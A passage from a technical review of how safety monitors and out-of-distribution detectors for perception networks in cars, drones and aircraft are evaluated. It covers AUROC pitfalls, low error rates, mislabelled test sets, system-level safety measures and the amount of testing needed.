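| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 87.5% | 38% |

A car that can tolerate only a few false alarms needs detector A. Detector B does better on another common score, the false alarm rate at 95% detection, but a false alarm rate of 38% would make either detector useless on the road.

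Papers on unfamiliar inputs often report a measure with a similar name, "FPR at 95% TPR", but they call familiar inputs positive. Their measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. In monitoring, where positives are the inputs that should be flagged, this is the share of positives missed at a 5% false alarm rate. Detector A would miss 38% by that measure and detector B 87.5%, which reverses the ranking in the last row of the table.

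As the threshold falls, the detection rate rises and precision, the share of rejections that are correct, usually drops. The area under the curve of precision against detection rate summarizes this trade-off. It is commonly computed by averaging the precision at the score of each positive. In the example with seven answers, precision is 1 at a score of 0.9 and 2/3 at 0.6, so the area is 0.83. If each of the five correct answers were replaced by 100 with the same score, the AUROC would still be 0.9, but precision at 0.6 would drop to 2/102 and the area to 0.51. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend this area over AUROC when positives are much rarer or much more common than negatives.

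Jaeger and colleagues prefer a score that also reflects the network's accuracy. Some detectors change the network, for example by adding dropout, and so change which answers are wrong. A detector that makes the network worse can get a better AUROC if the added errors are easy to spot. Their score averages the error rate among accepted answers over all acceptance rates from 0 to 100%. It falls if the network makes fewer errors or if the detector ranks them better.

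The next table gives this average, in percent, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. For the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar images that the network got wrong, so those errors would not obscure the result.

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Withheld kinds of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Artificial corruption | 6.9 | 8.3 |
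| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance, then a leading method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, improved results on two of the three sets of new classes and worsened them everywhere else. Across all the datasets, which also included wildlife photographs and medical images, no published method beat maximum softmax over the full range of conditions. Three years later, Li and colleagues still called maximum softmax highly competitive.

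Earlier comparisons may have underrated maximum softmax because of a rounding error. When a network is very confident, the computer rounds many softmax values to exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank those answers. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues raised the AUROC of maximum softmax from 0.86 to 0.95 by calculating with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit. A new method can seem to beat this baseline by that much if its developers don't correct the rounding.

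### When errors are rare

Test sets often contain about as many positives as negatives, but a good perception network makes few errors in normal service. Let π be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of errors and has a 5% false alarm rate. On a test set where half the network's outputs are wrong, 95% of the detector's alarms are real. If the network instead makes one error per 1,000 frames, a million frames contain 1,000 errors and 999,000 correct outputs. The detector catches 950 of the errors and raises 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

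At ten frames a second, this comes to about 1,800 false alarms an hour, against 34 real ones. Even if the false alarms came in runs of two seconds, there would be 90 runs an hour. The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real, and about 0.003% for there to be one false alarm an hour. A result at 5% is weak evidence of whether a detector can reach these rates, as detector B shows.

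The result also depends on how strictly the tester defines an error. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, the share of errors was 20%. At that rate, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be real. But many of those errors were boxes that fitted the runway imperfectly, which may or may not endanger the aircraft.

Most test sets also have no time order. The 2021 benchmark showed the monitors images in random order, so it could not measure how soon after a fault the alarm comes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on a simulated lunar lander, reports that delay.

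### Thresholds chosen with the test answers

AUROC can be calculated without a threshold, but a monitor in service usually needs one, and Jaeger and colleagues note that researchers often neglect the step of choosing it. Guérin and colleagues gave each monitor the threshold with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, except for Outside the Box, which needs no threshold. This compares the monitors on equal terms, but finding the best threshold requires the labels of the test images. A developer doesn't have labels for the images a vehicle will encounter, so the detection rates and precision in such a comparison are upper limits. The best threshold also changes with the share of errors. A threshold chosen on data where half the answers are wrong will usually reject far too many answers when only one in 1,000 is wrong.

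Ferreira and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by setting every threshold on familiar data alone, which proved hard to do well. For ODIN on the German signs, they set the threshold at the lowest confidence it gave on the training data, 0.0237. ODIN then rejected 99% of the familiar test signs. It uses a temperature of 1,000, which flattens the softmax values for the 43 sign classes until they all lie close to 1/43, or 0.0233, so a tiny shift pushes nearly every image across the threshold. ODIN's low score therefore reflects the threshold as well as the method.

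Picking the best of many settings on the test data inflates the score, even if every setting is equally good. Suppose a developer tries 20 combinations of layer and threshold on 100 errors, and each has a true detection rate of 80%. Chance moves each measured rate by about four points. If the results varied independently, the best of the 20 would reach about 87%. They usually vary together because every setting is tested on the same errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Developers can remove it by choosing the setting on one set of images and reporting the score on another. The second set should also contain conditions that the first does not, such as different weather, because the vehicle will meet conditions that nobody prepared for.

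### Known classes in "unfamiliar" test sets

ImageNet has 1,000 classes in its standard version, which makes it hard to find photographs that contain none of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers commonly used as unfamiliar data for ImageNet networks. These are the shares that did contain a known class:

| "Unfamiliar" set | Images with a known class |
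|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap was in the class names. Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. In other images, a known object was in the background. One photograph of a flying fox, a new class, also shows oranges, a known one. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as a mistake. A weaker network classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the picture, and this counted as a success.

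Errors of this kind limit the score that even an ideal detector can reach. A detector that accepts 95% of images with known objects and rejects all others will accept about 57% of the Places set, and the test will count all of these correct decisions as mistakes. The errors also distort comparisons between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from Species, the results improved by 25.6% for maximum softmax and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, so the faulty labels had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

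The same problem can affect newer results. Li and colleagues report that logit scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, and take this as evidence that networks are confident about unfamiliar images. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so part of the confidence could be justified.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean replacement, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images by hand. Many detectors still did not consistently outperform maximum softmax on these images. They also added simple artificial images like those a broken camera might produce, and several detectors that did well on photographs failed on these. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 new classes. Both sets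 contain single photographs for testing classifiers, so they do not fill gaps in the test data for road scenes.

### Missing labels in object detection

For an object detector, the test data need a box around every relevant object in every image, and human labellers overlook some. If they miss a distant pedestrian whom the network finds, the test counts the network's correct box as an error that the monitor should reject. If the network misses the pedestrian too, the test counts its output as correct and any alarm from the monitor as false.

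Even a few missing labels can distort a monitor's measured detection rate when real errors are rare. For example, if a network makes 20 real errors on 1,000 images, and a monitor catches 19 of them and rejects 5% of correct outputs, the monitor's true detection rate is 95%. If missing labels make ten correct outputs look like errors, the monitor will reject about 0.5 of those, and its measured detection rate will be 19.5 out of 30, or 65%. The distortion grows as the network improves, because the network makes fewer real errors while the labelling mistakes remain.

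Rechecking every image would be expensive, but testers can recheck only those where the labels and the network disagree. This corrects the first kind of mistake but not the second, because the labels and the network agree when both have missed a pedestrian. Testers need another source, such as lidar or neighbouring frames, to find these cases. If the monitor under test uses the same source, it will miss some of the same objects as the test, and its score will again overstate its performance.

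## Measuring what a monitor changes in the whole system

Even with perfect labels, a detection rate counts every error equally. A tree labelled as a street lamp, Ferreira and colleagues' example of a harmless error, counts as much as a missed pedestrian. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on a test route, and 10 of them endanger a pedestrian. Detectors A and B each reject 80 of the errors, so both have a detection rate of 80%. A rejects all 10 dangerous errors, but B rejects only 2 and leaves the other 8 in place.

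The consequences of an alarm also depend on when it comes and how the machine reacts. To measure them, a tester has to compare what happens to the machine with and without the monitor.

### Safety and mission returns

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for this comparison. They give each state of the world *z* a safety reward, which is low in a dangerous state such as a collision, and a mission reward, which is high when the machine is making progress. The return of a prediction at time *t* is the sum of the rewards that follow it until the episode ends at time *T*:

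R(x_t) = r(z_{t+1}) + r(z_{t+2}) + … + r(z_T)

Using safety rewards gives the safety return R_S, and using mission rewards gives the mission return R_M. Both depend on what supplies the perception: the network alone (*f*), the network with its monitor (*f*, *m*), or an imaginary network that is always right (*f\**). The three measures are averages over the inputs in the operational design domain, weighted by how often each input occurs:

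Safety Gain = average of [ R_S(f, m) − R_S(f) ]

Residual Hazard = average of [ R_S(f\*) − R_S(f, m) ]

Availability Cost = average of [ R_M(f) − R_M(f, m) ]

Adding Safety Gain and Residual Hazard cancels the term for the monitored system and leaves the average of R_S(f\*) − R_S(f), which is the hazard that the network's errors cause without a monitor. This total is the same for every monitor, so any increase in Safety Gain lowers Residual Hazard by the same amount. The hazard is measured relative to perfect perception, so a collision that worn brakes would cause even with perfect perception does not count.

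Unlike a detection rate, Safety Gain can be negative. Suppose the network is wrong in one frame in 1,000, and the monitor catches 80% of these errors but also rejects 5% of correct outputs. Let each missed error cost 1 unit of safety, and let each false alarm cost *h* units on average, because sudden braking sometimes causes a crash. The Safety Gain per frame is then

0.001 × 0.8 − 0.999 × 0.05 × h ≈ 0.0008 − 0.05h

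If *h* is greater than 0.016, the monitor makes the car less safe. Guerin and colleagues point out that selective-prediction measures cannot represent this kind of harm, because they include only errors on accepted inputs.

Nobody can calculate the exact returns, because that would require a model of everything that could follow each prediction. Guerin and colleagues therefore estimate the returns and average them over a labelled test set. This works only if the estimates reflect the real consequences and the test set contains situations in the proportions in which the machine will meet them. The results also apply only to one network in one operational design domain.

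### Scoring one image at a time

The simplest estimate treats every image separately. The safety return is 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the network is right and the monitor rejects its output, and 1 otherwise. Adding a monitor then changes the safety return only for the errors it rejects, from 0 to 1, and the mission return only for the correct outputs it rejects, from 1 to 0. Over *n* images, this gives

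Safety Gain = TP/n, Residual Hazard = FN/n, Availability Cost = FP/n

Calculated per image, Safety Gain is the number of wrong outputs the monitor flags divided by the number of images, and Availability Cost is the number of correct outputs it flags divided by the number of images. Dividing Safety Gain by the share of wrong outputs gives the detection rate, and dividing Availability Cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false alarm rate. The per-image version therefore adds no information about consequences, but it puts the two measures on the same scale.

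It also weights all errors equally. Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 counts the same as misreading a limit of 30 as 20. Developers can correct this by giving the errors different returns, based on a hazard analysis of the vehicle.

### How the choice of returns changes the verdict

Guerin and colleagues scored monitors for three systems, with two sets of returns for each. They chose simple monitors to demonstrate the measures rather than to get the best results.

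The first system was a small classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, tested on images with altered brightness. One monitor used the classifier's own activations, and the other used features from a separate autoencoder. When returns were based on the classifier's errors, the autoencoder monitor caught more errors than the activation monitor (a Safety Gain of 0.184 against 0.074) but reduced availability about twice as much (an Availability Cost of 0.304 against 0.154). When returns were based on whether an image had altered brightness, the autoencoder monitor again had a much higher Safety Gain, but this score does not depend on whether the classifier was right.

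Both monitors were also weak by the error-based figures. The activation monitor rejected 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, which is no better than chance. The autoencoder monitor rejected 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones.

The choice of returns mattered more in the other two systems, a simulated car and a drone:

| System | What the returns measure | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
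|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe landing zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone | Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in CARLA with twelve kinds of image damage, including smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. A car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The car braked if YOLOv5 reported a pedestrian in a fixed zone ahead. It also stopped whenever the monitor raised an alarm, which happened if the image had too little contrast or if a bounding box suddenly appeared in front of the car.

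The monitor did well on individual images, catching about three quarters of the errors and rejecting about 9% of the correct outputs. Guerin and colleagues then compared the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Without it, the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs (about 8 of 53). The monitor prevented only half of these collisions and reduced availability by 80%.

A false alarm affects only one frame in the image-by-image score, but it ends the drive in the replay. If frames were independent, a monitor that rejected 9% of correct outputs would get through 20 frames without a false alarm only about one time in six. Early stops can also inflate the Safety Gain, because a car that has already stopped never reaches the pedestrian. A monitor that raised an alarm in the first frame of every run would prevent all eight collisions. The simulated car could also stop instantly, unlike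 a real car.

The drone can no longer determine its position and must choose a landing zone from a camera image. A network labels each pixel, and circular areas without roads or buildings become candidates. The monitor checks these candidates again at full resolution. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. Guerin and colleagues used 70 images, each in its original form and with five kinds of damage. They did not score availability because safety is the only purpose of an emergency landing.

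When each candidate zone was scored separately, the two safety figures added up to 1, so they are evidently shares of the unsafe candidates, and 0.805 is a detection rate. When only the drone's final choice of zone was scored, the monitor removed only 0.108 out of a total hazard of 0.320, or about a third. On some images the monitor reduced safety, because rejecting a safe zone can leave the drone with a worse one or lead to a parachute landing on a road.

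### Three monitors on a runway detector

In 2026, Dario and colleagues used the per-image measures to compare their three runway monitors. The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, the second checks four properties of the image, and the third checks the network's activations. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported an extra runway.

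| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Images rejected | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 21% |
| Position and activations | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 27% |
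| Image and activations | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. With all three monitors, the detection rate is 0.097/0.202, or 48%. The monitors reject 0.097 + 0.311 = 0.408 of all images, or about 903 images. The network was wrong on about 215 of these and right on about 688, so about one in four rejections (0.097/0.408) is justified. The monitors miss about 232 other errors.

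This is only slightly better than rejecting images at random. The network is wrong on 20.2% of the images, so a monitor that rejected 40.8% of them at random would have a Safety Gain of 0.408 × 0.202 = 0.082. The three monitors together improve on this by 0.015, or about 32 images. They lower the error rate among accepted images only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The activation monitor alone lowers it to 18.1% while rejecting 11% of the images.

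Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gain (0.097) nearly equals the sum of their individual gains (0.127). If the three caught errors independently, their combined gain would be 0.102. They overlap slightly more than independent monitors would, and the totals don't suggest that each tends to catch errors the others miss.

Part of the cost comes from the scoring. The position monitor is supposed to reject any image taken outside the landing cone, but the rejection counts as a cost if the network found the runway. This happened in 78% of its rejections, because the network was almost as accurate outside the cone as inside. A tester who follows the specification can leave these images out. On the images inside the cone, the other two monitors together catch 33% of the errors and reject 24% of the correct outputs:

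| Monitor, inside the landing cone | Errors detected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 18% | 18% |
| Activations | 18% | 7% |
| Both | 33% | 24% |

Excluding the out-of-cone images therefore lowers the cost but does not rescue the image monitor, which performs at chance level on uncorrupted images.

The published 20.2% of images containing an error is slightly too low. Each image contains one runway, and the network found 78.1% of them, so at least 21.9% of the images must contain an error. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions. A bigger limitation is that the experiment scores individual images rather than landings. A slightly inaccurate box counts as much as a missing one, and no aircraft reacts to the alarms.

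### The same monitors on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues also scored the image and activation monitors on their corrupted images, which cover five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. Four of the fifteen settings show the range of results:

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Image monitor: Safety Gain | Image monitor: Availability Cost | Activation monitor: Safety Gain | Activation monitor: Availability Cost |
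|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The image monitor now catches far more errors than the activation monitor in most settings. In five of the fifteen settings, it does so by rejecting every image. In medium fog, it rejects 79% of the images, although the network's error rate is only six percentage points higher than on clear images.

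Dario and colleagues accept this Availability Cost because such conditions are rare. If 1% of images showed medium fog and the rest were clear, the image monitor's overall Availability Cost would rise only from 0.150 to 0.154, and nearly all of that total would come from clear images.

At medium severity, frosted blur nearly doubles the network's error rate, but the image monitor still rejects 19% of the images, the same share as without corruption. The four image properties the monitor checks evidently stay within their normal ranges.

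In heavy noise, the activation monitor rejects 6% of the wrong outputs and 46% of the correct ones. A likely reason is that the noise makes the network miss most runways, and this monitor can only check runways that the network reports. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems.

### Fuzzy rules for road conditions

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses the same measures for a monitor whose rules people can read. The 2025 paper groups driving images by weather, type of road, time of day and properties such as brightness and contrast. Each group has a typical example, called a prototype. A rule then takes the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, expect the object detector to be reliable", or unreliable. The rules are "fuzzy" because resemblance is a matter of degree:

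μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here *o* describes the current conditions, *p* is the prototype, and σ measures how widely the group spreads. μ is 1 when the conditions match the prototype exactly and falls towards 0 as they move away from it.

The method learned ten groups from 6,127 images in BDD100K, a public driving dataset. It linked two of them to unreliable detection. A typical example of one is a dark city street at night, and of the other, a city street under an overcast sky. Engineers can inspect these examples and exclude such conditions from the operational design domain.

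The test used the 87% of the 2,626 validation images that remained inside this domain. It counted errors in two ways. In one, the network was wrong if it missed any object. In the other, only a missed car directly ahead counted, because this could cause a collision. The comparison included several other classifiers that predict errors from the same conditions:

| Monitor | All misses: Safety Gain | All misses: Availability Cost | Hazardous misses: Safety Gain | Hazardous misses: Residual Hazard | Hazardous misses: Availability Cost |
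|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor has a much lower cost than the others, but the abstract's claim that it increases safety more does not match these results. It detected about 4% of all misses and none of the hazardous ones. For hazardous misses, having no monitor would have been better, because this one added a cost and no gain.

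The paper attributes the low gain to the choice of operating conditions, which leaves little hazard for a monitor to remove. This is plausible for hazardous misses, which occurred in about 0.5% of the images, but that is only about a dozen images, too few for a reliable comparison. The network missed at least one object in roughly 40% of the images, so there was much room for improvement on misses in general.

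Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, because that total is the hazard without a monitor. But for all misses, the published totals range from 0.396 to 0.475, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

A hazardous miss in a single image is not enough to cause a collision. In the paper's scenario, the tracking software loses a stopped car only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash follows after five more misses. A per-image score cannot distinguish a car that the network misses once from one it misses fourteen times in a row.

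### Letting the vehicle react

In a closed-loop test, the network's output controls a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and the vehicle's movement determines the next image. Testers can reset the simulator and run the same scenario with and without the monitor, as Guerin and colleagues did with their car.

SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella presented in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), is an early example of a monitor tested on simulated drives. It reconstructs camera images with an autoencoder, tracks the reconstruction error over time, and uses a probability distribution fitted to the errors to help set its alarm threshold. The researchers extended the Udacity driving simulator so that night, rain or snow could set in during a drive, and collected 765 labelled episodes of cars crashing or leaving the road. SelfOracle had a false alarm rate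 of 1% in normal conditions. Its area under the precision–recall curve was twice that of DeepRoad, an earlier method for checking inputs.

Ferreira and colleagues describe this set-up as a way to count both the failures a monitor prevents and its needless interventions. But SelfOracle's scores measure how well its alarms anticipate a crash, and whether the car could still avoid the crash depends on the reaction to the alarm.

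SelfOracle also does not use information from inside the driving network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) points out that SelfOracle's autoencoder and the driving network share only their training images. It therefore tests whether the driving network's own uncertainty can predict failures, and compares this approach with SelfOracle and ThirdEye. ThirdEye bases its warnings on attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network.

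In a 2020 study of an aircraft that taxis by camera, Cofer and colleagues let their monitors intervene. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the monitors prevented every runway excursion that the network would otherwise have caused in the tests. The strength of this evidence depends on how many there were. If a test included ten potential excursions, a system that prevents only 75% of them on average would still have about a 6% chance of preventing all ten. How often the aircraft stopped unnecessarily also matters.

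### Predicting collisions from the whole driving system

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that reads messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and predicts whether the car will collide within three seconds. An alarm can therefore result from a bad plan as well as from a perception error. Most of the useful information still seems to come from perception. A version that read only perception messages reached F1 scores of 28% on a highway and 62% at an intersection, compared with 30% and 68% for the full monitor.

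Cheng and colleagues tested it in CARLA with simulated sensors and Apollo's real perception software, so the tests included perception errors. They set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 5% per frame. The number of collision-free drives with an alarm follows from the published precision:

| | Highway, other cars cutting in | Intersection without protected turns |
|---|---|---|
| Test drives | 75 | 132 |
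| Drives that ended in a collision | 25 | 99 |
| Collisions with an alarm | 25 | 98 |
| Collision-free drives with an alarm | 42 of 50 | 26 of 33 |
| Median warning before the collision | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |

The monitor missed only one collision but raised false alarms in most of the safe drives. Highway drives lasted more than 400 frames on average, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame produced an alarm in most of them. Requiring three suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm only reduced the number of safe highway drives with an alarm from 42 to 39.

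The long warning times are also hard to interpret. On the highway, the median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, but only frames from the last three seconds were labelled dangerous, so more than half of the warnings came during frames labelled safe. Some of these may have been correct early warnings, and others may have been false alarms that happened to precede a collision.

For comparison, a simple rule based on time to collision raised an alarm in all 132 intersection drives, including the safe ones, and its median warning time was 1.1 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop. The learned monitor's 2.8 seconds would be just enough if the car began braking within 0.3 seconds, but the simple rule's warning would come too late for a full stop.

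EvoEye then searches for simulated drives that the monitor misjudges and retrains the monitor on them. At the same target false alarm rate, retraining raised the share of dangerous frames the monitor recognised from 49% to 56% on the highway and from 65% to 75% at the intersection. The alarms had no effect on the car in any of these tests, so Safety Gain cannot be calculated from the results. To measure it, Cheng and colleagues would have to connect the alarms to the brakes and repeat the drives.

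### From stored images to simulation and the road

Simulated drives take more time and computing power than tests on stored images, so developers want to know when simulated drives are necessary. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is, by its own account, the first empirical comparison of offline testing, which runs a driving network on stored data, with online testing, which lets the network control a vehicle.

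A later version, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), found that offline tests missed many of the safety violations that occurred in simulation, but that large offline errors always led to severe violations in simulation. Developers can therefore reject a network that has large offline errors without simulating it, but they need more than a good offline score to accept one.

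Small errors can have large effects in a closed loop because they add up. For example, a network whose estimate of the lane's direction is wrong by one degree in every frame would pass an offline test that tolerates errors of two degrees. But a car that follows this estimate at 20 m/s drifts about 35 centimetres sideways each second and is a metre off course after three seconds. The network then receives images from a position that may not appear in the stored data, and its errors may grow.

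Ul Haq and colleagues tested driving networks rather than monitors, but monitors can show the same gap. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that did well on single images but reduced the car's availability by 80%.

Ferreira and colleagues warn that simulators usually differ significantly from the real world, where unexpected threats can appear. Keser and colleagues' results for synthetic and real rain suggest that a Safety Gain measured in simulated rain could be much too high. Real images avoid this problem, but no collection of them covers every threat a vehicle may encounter.

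On the road, developers cannot repeat the same moment with and without the monitor, but they can let it run without acting on its alarms and record what it would have rejected. The correct answers are usually unavailable during the drive, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend storing all images and sensor values and labelling them afterwards. They also recommend repeating the evaluation periodically because conditions change. The recordings show how often the monitor would have interrupted a drive unnecessarily. Safety Gain is harder to estimate because dangerous errors are rare and a recording cannot show how other road users would have reacted if the car had braked.

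## How much testing a monitor needs

A few successes are weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. Even if a monitor had prevented all eight or so collisions in the simulated street test by Guerin and colleagues, its true failure rate could still be almost one third.

### The rule of three

If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule also works for hours of driving, and a single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

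| Claim at 95% confidence | Evidence needed with no failure | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 47,000 hours |
| Less than one failure in a million hours | 3 million hours | 4.7 million hours |
| Less than one failure in ten million hours | 30 million hours | 47 million hours |
| Monitor misses at most 1% of hazardous errors | 299 errors | 473 errors |
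| Monitor misses at most 0.1% of hazardous errors | 2,995 errors | about 4,740 errors |

A hundred test cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to collect 30 million hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. Testing to that level takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. The test cases must also occur with the same probabilities as in service, and the testers must have a sound way to tell right results from wrong ones.

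### Why frames are not trials

A car that records ten frames a second collects a million frames in 28 hours, but many of them can show the same error. For example, it can record 299 frames of the same overlooked pedestrian in half a minute. If the monitor rejects the first of these frames, it will probably reject the rest, so the tester has learned about one hazardous error, not 299.

The same problem affects failure rates. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a separate probability for a failure that directly follows another failure. If failures come in runs that average ten frames, the same failure rate produces only a tenth as many runs as it would isolated failures, so a short test can easily fall between runs. A test of *n* frames without a failure then supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 30/*n* instead of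 3/*n*.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by the monitor as one trial, regardless of how many camera or lidar samples it used. They include only decisions made under similar conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 m/s. They acknowledge that even these trials are at best approximately independent. The six successive decisions in their invented example log, for instance, all appear to come from a single approach, as the distance between a car and an object falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. Counting each whole encounter as one trial would be safer, though two encounters in the same fog bank would still be related.

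Testers also have to judge whether each of the monitor's decisions was right. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been needless. Testers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the monitor, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users. The log should also record which kind of mistake occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

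### What a monitor can add to the argument

Suppose the network fails hazardously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of these failures. Together they fail once in a million hours. If testers have shown each figure with 95% confidence, they can claim the combined rate with at least 90% confidence. Littlewood and Rushby summarise this rule as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts.

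Splitting the claim in two reduces the driving needed only if developers can obtain hazardous errors faster than they occur in ordinary traffic, for instance by simulating difficult scenes or deliberately inserting errors. Otherwise, at one hazardous failure in 10,000 hours, cars have to drive almost 3 million hours to produce the 299 failures needed to test the monitor. Showing directly that the whole system fails less than once in a million hours also takes 3 million hours.

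Those errors then have to be the ones the network really makes. If the monitor misses 30% of them instead of 1%, the combined rate is one failure in about 33,000 hours, 30 times higher. A gap this large can arise simply because both components find the same scenes hard. In the following invented example, 1% of encounters are difficult, and within each kind of encounter the two components fail independently:

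| Encounters | Network fails | Monitor would miss the failure | Both fail, per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (99%) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| Difficult (1%) | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 6 |
| All | 2 in 100,000 | 1% | 6 |

If testers insert errors evenly over all encounters, they will measure a miss rate of 1%. But half the network's real failures occur in the difficult encounters, so on the road the monitor misses 30% of failures. Multiplying the network's average failure rate by the 1% miss rate gives 0.2 double failures per million encounters, but the true number is 6. The difference is the covariance between the two failure probabilities, which Littlewood and Rushby say engineers typically don't know and cannot easily estimate.

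### Checkers and the errors they receive

Engineers knew about this problem before they used neural networks for perception. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, studied systems in which a primary program does the work and a checker looks for errors in its output. They noticed that many engineers distrusted claims that two full versions of a program fail independently, but accepted checkers as obviously good practice, partly because checkers are simpler. Their paper argues that the same difficulties affect both designs. Knowing how reliable the primary and the checker are separately is not enough to predict how reliable they are together.

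The central quantity is a checker's coverage, or detection rate, which depends on the program being checked as well as on the checker. Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that calculates sines and a check that rejects any result above 1, the largest value a sine can take. The check catches nearly all the errors of a faulty program that tends to return values like 1.3, but it misses the errors of one that returns 0.2 where the answer is 0.84.

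Some checkers are complete, meaning their specification covers every error. For example, if a program computes a reversible function, the checker can run the calculation backwards and compare the result with the original input. Nobody can do this for perception, because a list of pedestrian boxes does not contain enough information to rebuild the image. A learned monitor is therefore a partial checker, and no specification lists the errors it misses.

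As Guerin and colleagues point out, coverage also assumes that an output either succeeds or fails. But a pedestrian detector can partly succeed, for example by finding three people out of four.

### When one channel may be perfect

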